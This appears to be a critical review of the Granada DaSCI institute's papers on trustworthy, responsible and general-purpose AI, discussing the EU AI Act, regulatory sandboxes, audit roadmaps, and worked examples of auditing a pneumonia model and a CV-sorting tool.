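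They also write that nobody should use an AI system if its requirements conflict and no "risk-free trade-off" exists. Taken literally, this would rule out most systems, because adding noise to protect privacy usually reduces accuracy somewhat, and correcting for fairness can too. The standard in the 2019 guidelines is an ethically acceptable trade-off, which a developer could achieve.

### From trustworthy AI to a responsible AI system

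A system can meet seven requirements to very different degrees, but a regulator has to decide whether it may go on the market. "Connecting the dots in trustworthy Artificial Intelligence" therefore introduces the "responsible AI system", which ensures "auditability and accountability during its design, development and use". The system's specifications and the regulation that applies in its field set the standard for both.

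The paper's account of how responsible AI relates to trustworthy AI is confusing. It first calls trustworthy AI the broader idea and says that robustness and sustainability are not relevant to responsibility. In the next subsection, it describes responsible AI systems as ones that meet the requirements for trustworthy AI and also comply with AI regulation, which makes responsibility the stricter standard.

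The remark about robustness can't be right for high-risk systems, because the AI Act requires them to be robust and a responsible system has to comply with the Act. Díaz Rodríguez and colleagues were more cautious in a July 2023 summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, where they wrote that robustness "may not be relevant". The most consistent reading is that each field's law and specifications determine which of the seven requirements a responsible system has to meet, and how fully.

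*A Framework for Responsible AI Systems* (2025), a follow-up from the same group, repeats the definition almost word for word. This repetition is not evidence that anyone outside the group has adopted it.

Auditability lets an outsider check the system against the rules of its sector, general AI law, and the specifications of the particular application. Accountability then establishes who is liable for decisions based on the system's output. The authors describe this liability as applying once an audit has checked compliance. But someone harmed by a system that failed its audit or never had one needs to know who is liable at least as much. Responsibility can also move from one company to another, since a firm that adapts ChatGPT for a different, high-risk purpose may take on the legal duties of a provider.

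### Regulatory sandboxes

For the audits, the authors rely on regulatory sandboxes, supervised settings in which developers test a system before full release. European authorities had already used them for financial technology and blockchain. Before release, the developer and the regulator check the system and its documentation against the law, technical specifications and ethical principles. After release, the system's logs and performance figures are reported back, and the national authority can order corrections. The regulator may suspend certain rules for the trial, but participants remain liable for harm.

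The paper acknowledges that sandboxes are "still far from maturity". There was no agreed method for estimating a system's effect on society, and national procedures could conflict. At the time, Spain was leading a pilot and planning a voluntary quality seal for AI.

The paper overstates the legal role of sandboxes. In one passage it derives "a required pre-market use of regulatory sandboxes" from its definition, but in another it describes sandboxes as recommended by the AI Act. Under the amended Act, every member state should have at least one sandbox running by 2 August 2027, but companies don't have to enter one. High-risk systems must instead undergo a conformity assessment, a formal check that they meet the Act's requirements.

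### The healthcare case

As a practical case, the paper examines a blueprint for trustworthy AI in medicine from the Coalition for Health AI, an American association. The coalition follows the risk framework of the US standards institute NIST, in which an organisation maps, measures and manages its risks and governs the whole process. It wants medical AI to be useful, safe, accountable, transparent, explainable, fair, secure, resilient and protective of privacy.

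"Connecting the dots in trustworthy Artificial Intelligence" matches each of these values to one or more of the seven European requirements. The paper notes that environmental wellbeing and reproducibility have no explicit counterpart in the blueprint, and argues that this supports its definition, since different fields may demand different degrees of compliance. But the matching also leaves out human agency and oversight, which the paper doesn't mention. This gap matters much more in medicine, and the AI Act requires human oversight of every high-risk system. A field's own guidance can evidently be incomplete, and a definition that defers to that guidance will be incomplete in the same way.

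The case study compares lists and doesn't audit an actual system. The pneumonia model can illustrate an audit under the definition. Suppose its specification requires it to find 90% of cases, and the auditors test it on X-rays of 1,000 patients with pneumonia. The model finds 864 of 900 adult cases (96%) and 76 of 100 cases in children (76%). It passes because it finds 940 cases in total, or 94%. It would have failed if the specification had required 90% in each age group.

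The paper gives a good answer to this elsewhere. It says evaluators should break results down by the features that affect performance and record failures as well as successes. An auditor who did so would at least see the problem, but the definition doesn't say who should then change the specification.

Once the model is in use, accountability depends on its records. If it misses a child's pneumonia, the logs can show what score it gave and whether a doctor overruled it, which helps to decide whether the maker or the hospital is responsible. If the model counts as part of a regulated medical device, the Act's high-risk duties will apply only from August 2028. Until then, its auditors would have to rely mainly on medical device law and the specification.

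### The pause letter and the choice between uses and models

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful AI systems. "Connecting the dots in trustworthy Artificial Intelligence" describes the letter as a sign that technology had moved ahead of regulation, but does not say whether its authors would support a pause. The paper also quotes Geoffrey Hinton on the difficulty of giving AI goals that benefit people, Yuval Noah Harari on the need for safety checks like those for medicines, and Sam Altman of OpenAI on licensing. It concludes that "regulation is a key for consensus" among these voices.

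The agreement is more limited than this suggests. The letter's signatories wanted to stop training, Altman spoke of licences, and Harari wanted tests before release. All three proposals apply to AI systems before anyone uses them for a particular purpose. The authors, however, defend the draft AI Act's approach because it "regulates usages rather than models and technology themselves". They also praise three proposals from the Center for AI Safety, another American non-profit. One of these would extend scrutiny beyond applications to the data and design choices of the companies that build models.

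The final AI Act went further than the paper's rule. *Article 53*, in the European Commission's consolidated legal text, requires makers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, inform companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless they pose a systemic risk. Makers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate them, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*. These duties make sense because a hospital that builds on a language model can't document the model's training itself, and nobody can list in advance all the uses of a model that does many tasks.

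The authors' best reply is that they oppose regulating scientific progress but accept regulating products. The law makes the same distinction. It covers only models on the EU market and excludes earlier research and prototyping, according to IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide from an association of privacy professionals. This reply defends the claim about science but not the one about uses, because a model's maker must provide the documentation whether customers use the model for hiring or for writing poems. The authors also warn that the effects of generative models may be hard to reverse without regulation, so they might well accept the new chapter and give up the slogan.

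"Connecting the dots in trustworthy Artificial Intelligence" also reports an objection from the legal scholars Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt, who argue that the AI Act confuses trustworthiness with acceptable risk. Experts may judge a system's risk acceptable even when the public has no good reason to trust it, and a government can't create trust by ordering it. The paper's answer is that regulation has helped to build consensus about earlier technologies such as social networks and mobile phones. Social networks are a poor example, since people still argue bitterly about how to regulate them, and the answer doesn't address the difference between trustworthiness and acceptable risk.

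### When the rules are missing or late

A definition that relies on existing regulation becomes unclear in fields that have little of it. The AI Act adds no requirements for a minimal-risk system, so the auditor may have only the specification to check the system against, and the developer usually writes that. Whether a system counts as responsible can also change even if the system doesn't. For example, software that sorts job applications and keeps no logs would have broken the Act's logging rule from August 2026 on the original timetable. The Omnibus delayed that rule until December 2027, so the software may count as responsible under the definition for another sixteen months.

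The authors could reply that they meant responsibility in the legal sense and left the rest to trustworthy AI, which includes ethics whether or not a law exists. They also expected the law to lag behind and asked for "dynamic" regulation that follows new risks. Their examples included devices that decode text from brain signals, for which they cited Chile's law on mental privacy as a model. This distinction is reasonable, but it means that we learn little from hearing a system called responsible unless we also know which rules applied at the time. The Omnibus was also dynamic, but it both tightened the rules by adding a ban and loosened them by delaying the duties on high-risk systems.

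The authors concede several times that there is a gap between principles and practice. They write that principles are not sufficient and that the steps for a particular field "often remain under-specified". They hoped that standards, sandboxes and blueprints would close the gap, but it has largely remained. In May 2023, the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for detailed standards on high-risk AI, but the bodies missed the deadlines of April and August 2025. By October 2026, they had published one harmonised standard, on quality management, and were still developing the rest.

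According to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the text of the Omnibus, late standards and late national arrangements made the burden on companies heavier than legislators had expected. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, objects that the postponement only bought time and left excessive demands on high-risk systems in place. The authors can fairly answer that they had identified the missing link in 2023, and that the delay is a reason to finish the standards. But better standards would not settle Raposo's objection, which is to the demands themselves.

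## Auditable and general-purpose AI systems, 2023 to 2026

In May 2023, "Connecting the dots in trustworthy Artificial Intelligence" defended rules for particular uses of AI. Such rules only work if somebody knows what a system is for. Two months later, in *General Purpose Artificial Intelligence Systems (GPAIS)* (Triguero, Molina et al., 2023), four DaSCI researchers and Javier Del Ser proposed a definition of systems that have no fixed use and classified the methods for building them.

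### What counts as general-purpose

Triguero and colleagues started from four existing definitions of general-purpose AI, most of them written with legislation in mind. The draft AI Act of December 2022 covered systems that perform "generally applicable functions" such as speech recognition, so a simple dictation program would have qualified. A later proposal required a range of distinct tasks, including some the system had not been specifically trained for. Other researchers then wanted to exclude systems that can merely "be adapted" to new tasks, because they considered that criterion too broad. Triguero and colleagues disagreed, because a definition limited to the riskiest systems would leave out simpler methods they wanted to study.

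Their own definition is a matter of degree. A general-purpose AI system performs a range of distinct tasks effectively, and four characteristics determine how able and autonomous it is:

- how well it copes with tasks that arise later
- whether it is competent in areas outside its intended training
- how little data it needs to learn
- whether it recognises its own limits and acts on them to improve

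They also distinguish closed-world from open-world systems. A closed-world system faces only the tasks its developers trained it on, while an open-world system also faces new tasks later, often with little data. A hospital system trained to find fractures, pneumonia and tumours is closed-world if its developers have to retrain all of it before it can look for anything else. A large language model is open-world because people can adapt it to new tasks without retraining it from scratch.

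The definition's weak point is the word "distinct". *Operationalising the Definition of General Purpose AI Systems* (2023) had already warned that the people affected by the AI Act would need to know what counts as a distinct task. Triguero and colleagues don't settle this. They write that an image generator may not be general-purpose if making images is its only task, but one could also count portraits and synthetic medical scans as two tasks. The definition also describes every general-purpose system as "advanced", although they call closed-world systems the simplest kind and elsewhere reserve "advanced" for systems that can detect their own limits.

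None of this matters much for mapping research, which was the paper's purpose, but a regulator has to decide whether a given system qualifies. According to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), the final AI Act defines a general-purpose system as one that builds on a general-purpose model and can serve a variety of purposes. DaSCI's definition is wider and can include AutoML-Zero, a program that searches for new learning algorithms and contains no general-purpose model.

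### The taxonomy and the agents of 2026

The authors divide the methods into two families. In the first, a single model learns many tasks, either together (multi-task learning) or by training on a huge body of data and adapting afterwards (foundation models, which include large language models). In the second, which they call "AI-powered AI", one AI system designs another, for example by choosing its algorithm and settings, or enriches it by generating training data, teaching it how to learn or cooperating with it.

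The second family brings the institute's older specialities into the new field. *Evolutionary Computation for the Design and Enrichment of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Molina, Poyatos and colleagues, 2025) surveys how evolutionary algorithms can both design and enrich such systems.

The 2023 paper has one paragraph on agents. It mentions AutoGPT and MetaGPT, early programs in which language models split a problem into parts and worked on them separately, and describes the approach as promising. By 2026, agents working alone or in large teams often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The paper's taxonomy can classify them as cooperating systems, but other parts of the paper are out of date. It lists complex reasoning and initiative among the abilities that artificial general intelligence, which would match people at any intellectual task,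 would have but general-purpose systems lack. The best models of 2026 do reason at length. The distinction between closed and open worlds is also less informative now, because almost every agent encounters tasks that nobody planned for.

The fourth characteristic, knowing one's limits, has become more important. The 2023 paper raised concerns about models that state falsehoods with confidence. An agent with access to a company's files can also act on a falsehood, so it has to recognize when it doesn't know enough and stop to ask. The paper suggested active learning, in which a system picks out the cases that would teach it most and asks a person about them, and a supervision mechanism that helps it tell right answers from wrong ones. It concluded that no system at the time could diagnose itself in this way.

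Triguero and colleagues call for rules on how to audit general-purpose systems and who is accountable for them, and argue that understanding how the systems work would help regulators write those rules. Their taxonomy gives this argument some support. If a program builds a new model for every dataset, each model needs its own audit, whereas a flaw in one foundation model can reach every product built on it.

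### Responsible systems and trustworthy methods

In February 2025, *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Herrera-Poyatos, Del Ser and colleagues, 2025) covered auditing more fully than DaSCI's earlier work. It gave a roadmap for designing systems that others can audit and whose makers they can hold to account. Three of the six authors were at DaSCI.

DaSCI researchers later redefined trustworthy AI as a paradigm that covers all the technical approaches and tools for safe, legal and ethical AI. They define a responsible AI system as a particular product that has to pass an audit under the rules of its field. This distinction is clearer than in the 2023 account, which treated responsibility sometimes as the weaker standard and sometimes as the stricter one. Some overlap remains, because accountability is both one of the seven requirements of trustworthy AI and half of the definition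 of a responsible system.

The roadmap has four dimensions:

1. the regulatory context, for which the authors use the AI Act
2. trustworthy AI technology, together with standards and assessments
3. auditability and accountability
4. governance, which includes law but also companies' ethics committees, risk management and international bodies

### The conditions a system is built for

Before designing a model, developers should define its operational design domain, the conditions under which it is meant to work. The idea is common in automated driving, where a car's domain might be motorways in dry weather. For other systems, the roadmap includes in the domain the physical and digital environment, the region, the data sources, the users, the tasks, technical limits such as memory, and the applicable law. A responsible system should detect an input unlike anything in its training data and either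 warn the user or decline to answer. It should also detect when the world has changed so much that its training data are no longer reliable, which is a particular danger in finance.

This fits poorly with the institute's other line of research. A design domain lists tasks in advance, but an open-world system encounters tasks that nobody has listed. Developers can avoid this problem by writing a domain for each product instead of for the underlying model, so that a medical assistant and a recruitment tool built on the same language model have separate domains. That doesn't help with an agent that does whatever a company's staff ask. For open-world systems, Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues rely on continuous monitoring, which finds problems only once the system is in use.

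The second preparatory step is data quality, which means that the data are accurate, complete, consistent, reliable and suited to the domain. The most exact rule is that a system making a decision at time t should learn only from data available at time t. Otherwise, its test results will overstate how well it can perform in practice.

### Auditing before release and accountability after it

As in the 2023 paper, an audit checks a system against the law and its specifications, which now include the design domain. For high-risk systems, the audit covers seven subjects from the AI Act: risk management, data, logs, technical documentation, information for users, human oversight, and accuracy with robustness and security. Developers can prepare with ALTAI, a self-assessment checklist that the European expert group published in 2020. A successful audit should end in a certificate.

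Explanations are part of the evidence, and the authors want a list of explanation checks for each high-risk use. They distinguish six audiences: developers, designers, owners, users, regulators and society. They rank explanations by depth, from naming the most influential variables to identifying what causes what. They admit there is still "a long way to go" before each audience gets the right explanation.

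Accountability begins after release, when the operator monitors the system and checks whether it performs as well on new cases as it did in development. If a problem appears, the developers analyse the incident, reduce the risk and, if necessary, revise the design domain or collect better data. The redesigned system then goes through a new audit. This is a sensible engineering process, but it mostly covers how to repair the system. The paper gives no rule for dividing liability between a developer, an employer and a data supplier, or for compensating someone the system has already harmed.

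Their ten closing lessons are mostly recommendations. They call for trustworthy AI methods, audit metrics, explanations for the people affected, certification, international governance, inclusive development, a balance between regulation and innovation, cooperation between people and AI, continuous safety monitoring, and rules that can change quickly. The call for metrics matters most because auditing, certification and monitoring all depend on them. The authors say metrics must suit each use, but they don't provide any.

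### A tool that sorts job applications

The roadmap names CV-sorting software as a high-risk case. For a tool that shortlists laboratory technicians for a Spanish company, the design domain could be applications in Spanish for junior posts. An auditor could test the boundary by submitting applications in German or for management jobs and counting how many the tool flags as outside the domain.

The rule about time is easy to break here. Suppose employees update their CVs after joining, and many add the company's own safety course. If the developers train the tool on these updated CVs, it may learn that the course predicts a successful career, even though outside applicants can't have taken it. Comparing the date of each CV entry with the date of the hiring decision would expose the error.

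Fairness can be measured too, but the result depends on the measure. If 600 women and 400 men apply and the tool shortlists 120 of each, it selects 20% of the women and 30% of the men, so the women's rate is two thirds of the men's. But if 150 women and 150 men were qualified, and everyone shortlisted was among them, the tool found 80% of the qualified applicants in both groups. An auditor could fail the tool on selection rates and pass it on the share of qualified applicants it found. The second measure also depends on who decided which applicants were qualified. If past managers did, their prejudices may affect the result.

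The table applies ordinary tests to the roadmap's steps:

| Step | What an auditor can measure | What remains a judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Design domain | Share of out-of-domain applications that the tool flags | Whether the domain suits the job |
| Data quality | Gaps, duplicates and entries with the wrong date | Whether past hiring decisions deserve imitation |
| Fairness | Shortlisting rates and errors for each group | Which measure counts and how large a gap is acceptable |
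| Explanation | Agreement between the explanation and the tool's behaviour | Whether it gives a rejected applicant enough to object |
| Human oversight | Share of planted mistakes that recruiters catch | How many they ought to catch |
| Logs | Whether an outsider can reconstruct a decision | Who is liable for it |
| Monitoring | How well the people hired perform | How well the rejected applicants would have performed |
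| Governance | Whether policies and committees exist | Whether they influence decisions |

Most steps therefore have a usable test, but few have a pass mark. Monitoring is also difficult because the company never sees the work of applicants it rejected, so the tool could reject good candidates for years while its record looked excellent. The company could interview a random sample of rejected applicants, which would cost money but reveal some of these mistakes.

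### The 2026 version

*A Framework for Responsible AI Systems* is the 8 January 2026 revision of the roadmap, under a new title. It has five dimensions: domain definition, trustworthy AI design, auditability, accountability and governance. Domain definition was previously a preparatory step. Auditability and accountability are now separate, and the regulatory context no longer has its own heading.

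The new order follows the life of a system more closely, and a developer could follow it step by step. The authors also put more weight on the links between the dimensions and on feedback from later stages to earlier ones, though in the 2025 version, a faulty system already went back for redesign and another audit. They criticise principle-based approaches for fragmentation and gaps in implementation. Their own framework also has an implementation gap, since they list adapting it to particular sectors and putting it into operation among the remaining challenges.

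### What the funded projects have produced

The roadmap came out of IAFER, a research programme on ethical, responsible and general-purpose AI in risky settings. The European Union's recovery fund pays for IAFER through Spain's digital ministry. DaSCI's *Launch of the University Industry Chair in Artificial Intelligence* describes a four-year collaboration with the energy company Repsol under Herrera's direction, and the University of Granada lists Triguero as joint leader.

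IAFER's publications page lists only the survey of evolutionary algorithms by Molina and colleagues. The page is evidently incomplete, because Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues also credit the programme. Both papers are overviews, and neither tests an auditing method on a working system. The programme has also held a public workshop on health and AI. On the programme's website, DaSCI states that general-purpose AI aims at machines "capable of performing any human intellectual task". This confuses general-purpose AI with artificial general intelligence, a mistake that Triguero and colleagues had tried to clear up.

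The cybersecurity counterpart, IAFER-CIB, has ADIA Lab as a partner. DaSCI's *About IAFER CiB* lists its aims as international collaboration, contact with industry and research on responsible AI for cybersecurity. The planned research includes detecting anomalies, protecting critical facilities and combining federated learning with blockchain, a shared record that is hard to alter. IAFER-CIB's output includes educational material, such as DaSCI's introduction to general-purpose systems.

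The most concrete software in this area is FLEX, the privacy tool that Granada built with INCIBE. It may have come from an earlier project on federated learning and privacy, which the University of Granada lists as ending in 2024. IA2, which also ended in 2024, was closer to auditing. Natalia Díaz Rodríguez led this project on explainable AI as an interface for auditing algorithms.

CEREBRA-AI is a much larger, four-year European project with almost €15 million from the EU and 31 participating organisations in 14 countries, according to Canal UGR's *La Universidad de Granada participa en CEREBRA-AI* (2026). The Greek company Neuralio AI coordinates it, and the partners held their launch meeting on 9 and 10 September 2026.

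It is unclear whether DaSCI takes part in CEREBRA-AI. Simula, a Norwegian research laboratory in the consortium, lists the University of Granada as a partner on its project page, *CEREBRA-AI*, but the page mentions neither the institute nor a task for Granada. The university's list of DaSCI's current projects doesn't include CEREBRA-AI, though the list may be older than the project. The subject would suit the institute. The partners want to build a general-purpose platform that combines neural networks with explicit symbolic reasoning, as DaSCI's researchers did on a small scale with the façades of MonuMAI. A second component would coordinate specialist models and detect changes in the data, a third would connect the platform to robots and simulations, and a fourth would handle explanations, fairness audits and compliance with the AI Act.

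The partners plan to try the platform in healthcare, mobility, energy, the environment and manufacturing. They aim to improve performance by at least 20%, but Simula gives no baseline for that figure. They also aim to reach level 5 on the nine-level technology readiness scale, at which the technology is tested in a realistic setting but is still far from a finished product.
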